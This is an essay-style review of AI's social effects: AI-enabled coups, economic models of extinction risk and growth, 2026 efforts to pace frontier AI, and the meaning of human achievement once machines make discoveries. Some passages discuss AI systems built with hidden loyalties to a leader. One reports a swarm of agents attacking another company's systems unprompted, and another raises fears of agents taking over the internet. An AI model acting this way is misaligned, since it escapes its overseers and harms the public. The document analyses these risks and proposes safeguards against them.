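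Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI's feedback loops are probably still too weak to sustain themselves, so a lead is unlikely to become permanent through research alone for now. To make it permanent, the leader would have to use its temporary advantage to hold rivals back, for example by buying up scarce chips or persuading a government to restrict competitors.

*How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* argues that other developers will soon match the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to attack computer systems, and that models anyone can download eventually will too. This would weaken the leader's advantage and so reduce the danger from a single dominant company or state, but it would also let many smaller groups cause serious political disruption.

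AI labour could also mean that rulers no longer need people's cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and failed partly because military units didn't attack the Russian parliament. Suppose carrying out an illegal order takes 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing or warning the public. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply and stay silent is about one in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the order takes only ten people, the chance is about 90%. Real soldiers influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but fewer people would be in a position to refuse or warn the public.

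In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that needing human help restrains leaders, and that AI could weaken this restraint by replacing that help. They describe leaders who replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to them personally, and developers who build hidden loyalties into systems that others use. They also worry that a few people inside an AI company or government could have sole access to its most capable systems. There is good historical evidence that needing human help restrains leaders, but how far AI could replace that help is still a conjecture.

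Proposed safeguards include AI that refuses to assist in a coup, independent checks for hidden loyalties in AI systems, and buying important government systems from several suppliers. Refusal by AI would restore some of the restraint that soldiers now provide. But while some soldiers may obey a ruler's illegal order and others refuse, a thousand copies of one AI system would probably all make the same choice, so a great deal would depend on who had trained it and who could change its instructions. With several suppliers, a ruler would have to corrupt more than one system.

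## Choosing the pace of automated research

Automated research could make people much richer and healthier, but it could also lead to a catastrophe that kills everyone. A society with some control over its own development therefore has to choose how fast to go. Economists have built several models of this choice, and in 2026 companies and governments made their first serious attempts to act on it.

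### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

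Jones also needs a value for a year of life. American estimates put it at around $250,000, about six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000.

In his simpler model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a 1% risk of extinction. One more year of use therefore raises everyone's future consumption by 10% and reduces their expected future by 1%. This is worthwhile as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times a year's consumption. That value starts at six times a year's consumption and rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them.

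When γ is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the multiple reaches ten, so society should use the AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. When γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, the limit falls from ten times a year's consumption to five, and society shouldn't start at all. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, so the results are useful mainly for showing how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

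His second model treats AI as a single gamble. Either everyone dies at once, or growth rises permanently from 2% to 10% a year. The table gives the largest risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%. In the model, the value of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. That value is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and never more than 7, so unlimited wealth makes a year of life at most a sixth better than it is today.

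Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and each added year is worth at least 6. If AI did this but left growth at 2%, the largest acceptable risk would still be about 26%, so longer lives account for nearly all of the 29% in the table.

Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk of extinction if AI leaves lifespans unchanged, but raises it if AI extends life. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans are unchanged, but rises from 30% to 91% if the death rate halves. It reaches 91% because the model adds up everyone's years of life, and longer lives mean a larger population in every future generation. This result seems a better reason to doubt that way of adding up than to accept a 91% risk of extinction. Jones also points out that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction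 as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, a view many people would reject.

### What the gamble leaves out

The risk is fixed in these models, but in reality safety research might lower it. Jones acknowledges that delay could then be the best choice. His assumptions can be used to calculate how far the risk must fall to make a delay worthwhile. With a γ of 2, longer lives and a 10% risk today, it must fall to about 9.5% for a one-year delay and about 7.6% for a five-year delay. So a person who would accept a 29% risk if there were no alternative should still wait a year for a fairly small improvement in safety.

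The models also have a single decision-maker and no rivals. In a hypothetical race between three countries, each adds three percentage points of extinction risk by developing AI and values its own gains at 4.9 points, the threshold for a γ of 2. The total risk of nine points is more than the gains are worth to any of them, so all three would prefer that nobody went ahead. But each continues, because stopping alone would mean giving up gains worth 4.9 points to remove only three points of risk.

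The models also give everyone the same gains. Jones notes that poor people might accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. But if most of the new income went to the owners of machines, a worker whose wages didn't rise would face the same risk of death for little or no gain, unless the new medicine reached them too.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large.

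American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones calculates that if the danger is spread over 20 years, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified. In his full model, most scenarios justify spending at least 1%, even if future generations are given no value. Klement reports in *preventing the terminator scenario*, an investor's newsletter, that the justified spending rises to 29.5% in a scenario that counts them.

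For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $300 billion a year. The calculation shows that safety would be worth this much if money could buy it, but it doesn't show that researchers could use so much money well. The justified amount falls if spending removes only a small part of the risk. Jones is still confident that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

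### When faster growth could be safer

Jones compares AI with a world that is safe without it. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, instead start from a world where existing technology, such as nuclear weapons, makes even halting progress dangerous. They argue that faster progress typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it temporarily raises the risk.

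One reason to speed up research is that society would spend less time at each level of technology. If a dangerous stage lasts 100 years and carries a 0.5% risk each year, the total risk is 39%. Getting through it in 50 years cuts the total to 22%. But this works only if the yearly risk doesn't rise much with speed. If going twice as fast doubled the yearly risk, the total would be back at 39%.

The other reason is that richer people will give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise as an economy develops and later fall, a pattern called a Kuznets curve. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) suggested that humanity may be near the top of this curve, able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend what is needed to prevent it. But in the same model, if risk grows steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly gets harder, people may be unable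 to avoid an eventual catastrophe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. Below that rate, slowing growth makes people poorer and less safe.

This is a strong argument against permanent stagnation, but a weaker one for hurrying AI research. Another version of the paper limits the result to acceleration that affects all sectors equally. If AI speeds up AI research first, as it seems to be doing, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner without matching progress in safety. Wealth alone also wouldn't bring the risk down if, as a commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* says, fear of being conquered can push countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are.

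### Adopting a technology while learning about it

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) studied how quickly society should adopt a technology with both large benefits and large costs. As Jones summarises their result, delaying adoption can be best when the costs are partly irreversible. Waiting gives people time to learn about the harms before they are stuck with them.

For example, an AI system that runs a country's power grid might save $10 billion a year but have a 20% chance of a hidden fault that would cause $200 billion of damage. If a two-year trial in one town would reveal the fault, waiting costs $20 billion in lost savings and avoids an expected loss of $40 billion. If engineers could limit the damage to $10 billion by shutting the system down at the first sign of trouble, the expected loss would be $2 billion, and the country should adopt the system immediately.

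The argument depends on harms showing up in a small trial, but a small trial might miss a fault that appears only when thousands of AI systems interact. A country that waits may also lose more than two years of savings if its competitors don't wait.

### Choosing which research to automate

Policy can affect the direction of research as well as its speed. Economists call this directed technical change. Companies put their researchers and computers where they expect the most profit, so taxes, subsidies and rules can move research from one field to another. A carbon tax, for instance, makes research on clean energy more profitable without slowing research in general.

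Jones argued in 2016 that as people get richer, it may be best to redirect innovation towards technologies that save lives. His later results for AI suggest the same priority, since most of the gain that justifies taking risks comes from medicine. Automating medical research before AI research might secure much of that gain at lower risk, if today's AI can do the medical work.

Weak links are another reason to be selective. They slow AI's benefits, but Jones argues that they may bring its dangers forward. Someone with an AI that is superhuman only at software could already do great harm by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory.

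Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies move computing power from making AI more capable to serving customers and to other research, including safety. Companies would first start reporting regularly how they use their computing power, and independent auditors would check the reports. In the paper's example, the share of computing power used for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51% and the share for other research from 4% to 11%.

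If computing power accounts for 40% of research effort and σ is 1, this cut of about 70% would reduce effort on capabilities by 38%. The reduction would be larger if AI systems did most of the research, because they run on the same chips. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they consider too little time to solve the main problems.

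A practical difficulty is that the same work can serve both purposes. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes the model both safer and better at research. Auditors would have to classify such work, and companies would have a reason to call it safety research.

### Attempts to set the pace in 2026

In July 2026, an open letter from employees of leading AI companies called for "Pacing the Frontier", meaning slowing AI development without stopping it. In August, Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading companies seemed to have paused, like racing drivers behind a safety car, but without any formal agreement.

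Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

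He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the AI of the time was too weak for researchers to learn much from it about controlling stronger systems. They can learn much more from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. Third, they would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step. By early December, OpenAI had also announced that it would allow some form of embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

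Governments did not go as far. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that encourages similar checks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

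The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release. Sharing them could make both countries' AI safer, but neither government announced a limit on the speed of AI development.

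### Delays and speed limits

Anthropic provided the clearest test of whether a company can slow down when it announced on 30 November that it had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with over 100 more to follow.

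A loss of six weeks is substantial compared with a rival's lead, but small compared with the recent acceleration. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, a year that loses six weeks still brings about 1.8 times as much progress as a year used to.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". The company also complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google since mid-October.

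In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now calls for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, safety standards that rise with a model's abilities, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Authorities could extend the wait, and could block training or deployment of models that fell short of the standards. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait that exempts safety research.

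A waiting period sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. A 60-day wait would limit a company to six generations a year, and a 90-day wait to four. That would prevent a singularity but still allow very fast progress. If each generation doubled AI's ability, six generations would multiply it by 64 in a year, and four by 16. The wait guarantees people time to examine each new model, but this helps only if they can learn enough in that time and someone can then stop the next generation.

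OpenAI's proposal, published the same day, would limit how much smarter than people AI may become. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is easier to measure than intelligence, but companies would have to use the same test text. Later training or better tools could also make a model more dangerous without changing its base model's score.

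### Too little or too much?

Argil co-founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also warns that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let today's leaders shut out competitors. Both are real risks of licensing, and the second is a good reason to regulate only the most capable models, as Amodei proposes. But leaving the decision to companies also gives a few unelected people power over everyone's safety.

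Others think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international deal. Research would resume only if China refused, and then slowly. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

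How much the United States would lose by slowing down depends heavily on how China would respond. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and copy proven methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. The article concludes that limiting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it.

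The one-year delay that Larsen and Dean estimate would be longer than the present lead and slightly shorter than the larger gap. The larger gap overstates how much time the United States could spare, because Chinese companies have already learned from existing models. A six-week delay is well within either figure, but a slowdown of many years would exceed both, which is why Lifland's plan needs China's agreement.

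Support for restrictions was growing in Washington by the end of November, and Lotz expected the balance of power there to shift soon. Until a law passes, any delay depends on companies continuing to wait voluntarily. Anthropic has promised to postpone training again if its security and alignment aren't good enough by January. By then it will also have to answer to the shareholders it gained by listing on the stock market in November.

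## Achievement and purpose when machines make the discoveries

AI may eventually make all the important discoveries, however slowly society proceeds. Even if everyone were safe and well off by then, people could lose something that money doesn't replace. To separate the possible losses, suppose a mathematician spends two years proving a theorem that a machine could have proved in a minute.

Her work may be valuable because people now have the theorem, because she understands why it's true, because she found the proof herself, or because people needed her to find it. Machines affect each of these differently:

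| How the proof comes about | People have the theorem | She understands it | She found it | People needed her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She finds it, and no machine could have | After two years | Yes | Yes | Usually only for a few years |
| She finds it, but a machine could have | After two years | Yes | Yes | No |
| A machine finds it and explains it to her | After a minute | Yes, perhaps less deeply | No | No |
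| A machine finds it and nobody can follow it | After a minute | No | No | Perhaps, to make sense of it |

The clearest loss is that of being needed, but it is smaller than it looks. Thurston points out in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that when a group of mathematicians is making progress, someone is almost certain to prove the theorems in its path. If a colleague would have proved a theorem three years later, the mathematician who proved it first was needed only to get it three years sooner.

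In medicine, having the knowledge probably matters more than everything else in the table. Patients would be right to object if scientists delayed a cure so that a human could discover it.

### The achievement gap

In her book *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process by which someone competently brings about a result. Difficulty means effort, and competence means roughly knowing what you're doing. Winning the lottery is very hard, but *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017), a summary of her account, explains that it isn't an achievement because the winner just got lucky. Bradford thinks achievements are valuable because they exercise the will and the ability to reason at the same time.

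By this definition, the mathematician has achieved as much as she would have in 1950, because the machine didn't make her two years of work any easier or her reasoning any less competent. The danger is that she won't attempt the next theorem, because a machine can give her the proof in a minute and no university will pay her to spend two years on it.

In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) argue that automation produces good results for which nobody deserves much praise. They judge an achievement by the value of the result, the person's contribution, the effort or training it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. Automation can reduce all of these except perhaps the last.

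Lee Sedol, who won 18 world titles at the board game Go, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired three years later, saying that even as number one he would no longer be at the top. AlphaGo's programmers can't take credit for its winning moves, because the program worked out its own strategies and often surprised them. A scientist who gives an AI system a goal and gets back a finished proof is in much the same position. A technician who carries out experiments that AI designed can take even less credit.

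Danaher and Nyholm also say that people can't earn extra praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. If the mathematician knew about the machine, her two years might look like walking 500 miles to deliver a letter she could have e-mailed. But people do admire long walks when the aim is to walk, so the praise she deserves depends a lot on what she was trying to do.

The argument better supports the claim that automation closes off particular achievements than the claim that people will have fewer achievements overall, since a mathematician with AI might finish projects that would otherwise have taken several lifetimes. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a published reply, accepts the general worry about meaningful work but argues that the idea of a gap rests on several ambiguities. Difficulty may also matter less than Bradford thinks. A poet who writes a great poem in one effortless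 hour has surely achieved something. *Not Always Worth the Effort* argues that achievements can be valuable for exercising human capacities other than the will. If so, AI could make research easier without making it worthless.

### Understanding as the aim

William Thurston, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in a 1993 essay that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand and think more clearly about mathematics. The computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map was controversial. Thurston thought few people doubted the result, but many still wanted a proof they could understand.

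Thurston had seen results arrive faster than other mathematicians could understand them. Early in his career he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out". He thought interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard to learn from. He had assumed that other people mainly wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and to get credit for theorems.

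When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he instead mailed out notes that tried to convey how he thought. They eventually went to about 1,200 people, many of whom ran seminars on them. According to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), a school of thought grew up around his geometric vision. The two episodes differ in other ways, but they suggest that a large number of machine proofs need not drive people out of a field if they can learn from the proofs.

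Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had prompted Thurston's essay, replied in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that he was an extraordinarily powerful mathematician who should be careful about generalising from himself. Other people may need rigorous written proofs where he could manage with informal ones.

AI has made it easier to have a proof without understanding it. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logical proof, which a computer can check, from an intelligible one, which shows people why the theorem is true. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write an enormous one without grasping its main ideas. On 20 November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, while working with Claude. The proof is about 250,000 pages long,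 according to Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*. Reading it at 50 pages every working day would take about 20 years.

If understanding is what matters, people still have plenty to do as long as machines explain their results badly. But M. Levent Doğan, a mathematician in Munich quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), asks why AI should become excellent at proving theorems yet remain unable to explain them. In one of the two futures imagined in *On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025), machines tailor explanations to each person. A mathematician could then learn in an afternoon why a theorem is true. Someone who struggled with the problem for two years would probably understand it better, but people can get that benefit from problems that have already been solved.

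### How mathematicians reacted in 2026

Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* is based on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at their world congress in July 2026. Many were optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future. Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected the way people study mathematics to change but not the joy they get from it. Jacob Tsimerman, another of that year's medallists, expected AI to surpass professional mathematicians very soon and was joining OpenAI's safety team.

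Something like the example had already happened to some mathematicians. Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, had twice spent considerable time on a problem that GPT 5.6 Pro then solved at the first attempt. He called the experience "very strange and not particularly pleasant", according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. A doctoral student quoted in Mint's *Zero-sum game?* described a "spiritual crisis" and feared that mathematicians were becoming spectators.

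*What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026) reports that mathematicians seem more concerned about the experience of doing mathematics than about jobs. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student who uses AI heavily, told Understanding AI that he wants it to help him process his own ideas faster, not to replace them. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, argues that machines can't take over all of mathematics any more than they can take over all dancing, because it is by definition something people do. That definition means human mathematics can continue, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for it or that it will lead to anything new.

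Credit is a separate problem. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, says young mathematicians may lose years of work to the rush of AI results. Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University told Mint that shared understanding was always the real product and that published theorems were "residue". If he's right, universities could reward people for explaining and connecting results. But the prospect of that reform doesn't help a student who has spent four years on a theorem and now has to apply for jobs.

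These reactions come mostly from people who attended a congress or chose to write about AI, and many of the best known already have secure careers. *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) finds responses on mathematicians' blogs generally positive, but Avigad told Understanding AI that people earlier in their careers tend to be more anxious. Scientists in other fields may feel differently. The physicist Rikab Gambhir joked that AI would free him for "the important work of publishing papers instead of doing physics" (*Why are we even doing all this?*, 2026).

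### Research as a game

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but that would not be playing golf. Suits imagined a utopia where machines provide everything people want, including scientific knowledge, and argued that playing games would be the main thing left to do.

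On this view, the mathematician had a reason to spend two years on the theorem. She wanted to prove it without the machine, and the difficulty was part of what she wanted. John Danaher developed the idea in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), where he welcomes the end of paid work and argues that people could flourish in pursuits with no wider practical stakes. Even when the outcome of a game is trivial, the players develop real skill and can achieve something by Bradford's definition.

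Suits saw a difficulty with his own utopia, which is that many people couldn't bear to think of their lives as mere games. His hero, the Grasshopper, foresees that they would persuade themselves that houses built by people were better than those built by machines, and that solved scientific problems needed solving again. The mathematician might be happy treating research as a game, but miserable if she had gone into it to discover something nobody knew.

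De Toffoli and Duede think that mathematicians don't need to retreat into games. Mathematics has no equivalent of checkmate, and it includes developing concepts, choosing questions and teaching as well as solving problems. This is a good answer to the claim that AI has "solved" mathematics, but it helps less if AI also becomes better at those other things, as Tsimerman expects.

Also, treating research as a game is acceptable only when nobody urgently needs the result. A mathematician harms no one by ignoring the machine if her theorem has no use, but it would be terrible for a doctor to ignore it while looking for a treatment for a dying child.

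### Purposes that survive

According to Hammerton's (2024) review, Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) distinguishes shallow redundancy, where machines do all the paid work, from deep redundancy, where they do almost everything better, including what people do for their own improvement. Bostrom thinks a good culture of leisure could largely solve the problem of shallow redundancy. Deep redundancy is harder to solve. If a machine could safely edit a mathematician's brain to give her a perfect understanding of a theorem, she wouldn't need to study it.

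Bostrom argues that life could still contain intense pleasure, rich experience and activities people do for their own sake. He also describes two kinds of purpose that would give people a reason to make an effort. In "artificial purpose", someone takes on a goal because it is demanding. The Independent gives the example of climbing Everest, which nobody needs to do. In "sociocultural entanglement", people value something partly because a particular person did it, as with a handmade gift.

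The mathematician could join a competition that forbids AI, or she might have promised her old teacher that she would try to settle his favourite conjecture herself. If a machine settled it, she still wouldn't have kept her promise. Purposes like these remain however capable machines become, provided people still care who did the work.

Some theories of meaning require more, such as the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's view that a fully meaningful life has to produce something good, which a redundant person couldn't do. Hammerton reports Bostrom's reply that loving and appreciating the good may be enough, but notes that Bostrom doesn't work out how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a loss of meaning. Even on Metz's view, total redundancy seems unlikely if people keep needing one another's company. For example, the mathematician's friend may want her at his bedside even if a machine is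 a better nurse.

### Chess and Go after the machines

Chess is the best-known example of people continuing an activity after machines surpassed them at it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2022, Chess.com passed 100 million registered members. Many of those accounts are inactive, and the pandemic and a popular television series helped attract players, but losing to machines didn't end people's interest in the game.

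Players can also learn from machines. Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021 and found that human play improved markedly after superhuman programs arrived. But the chance to learn from these programs did not console Lee Sedol, who retired.

Chess suggests that people can still enjoy finding things out, and feel a sense of achievement, when machines do it better. It is a poor guide to how people will feel when they are no longer needed, because chess moves never had practical uses such as curing disease. Chess arbiters can also search players for hidden computers, whereas mathematicians work unobserved for years. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) raises the concern that AI will make mathematicians suspicious of one another. If nobody can tell whether a person or an AI found a proof, prizes for human proofs will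 be hard to award fairly.

### Work, income and purpose

Unemployment usually takes away income and purpose together, but some studies have separated the effects of losing each. Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998) followed German men and found that unemployment lowered their satisfaction with life far more than the lost income could explain. In a field experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, Hussam and colleagues (2022) gave some paid work, some the same weekly sum without work, and some neither. Paid work improved psychological well-being and cash alone didn't, though the benefit was concentrated among men. Two thirds of those given work were willing to continue for a time without pay.

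This is good evidence that work can matter for reasons other than money. But it doesn't separate the effect of feeling useful from the effects of having company, a routine or something to do, which people could also get outside work, for example from a chess club.

Studies of retirement suggest that social expectations greatly affect how people feel about not working. Charles (2004) found that retirement improved Americans' well-being once he allowed for the possibility that unhappy or unhealthy people may retire sooner. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they officially retired, although they had no job before or after. Presumably they no longer felt they were failing to meet others' expectations.

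If everyone stopped working, that kind of shame might disappear. Clark (2003) found that unemployment hurt British men less when more people around them were also unemployed. But in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930, most families lost their work together and many people still became apathetic. They borrowed fewer library books even though they had more time to read. The villagers were also very poor, so Marienthal can't show what would happen to people who were unemployed together and rich.

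Retirees can look back on decades of work and often have relatives or charities that need their help. A child born after machines had taken over would have no memory of being needed and might never expect to be. The child might not miss being needed, just as few people today miss hunting for their food. Studies of people who have lost a job can't settle this, because those people all grew up expecting to work.
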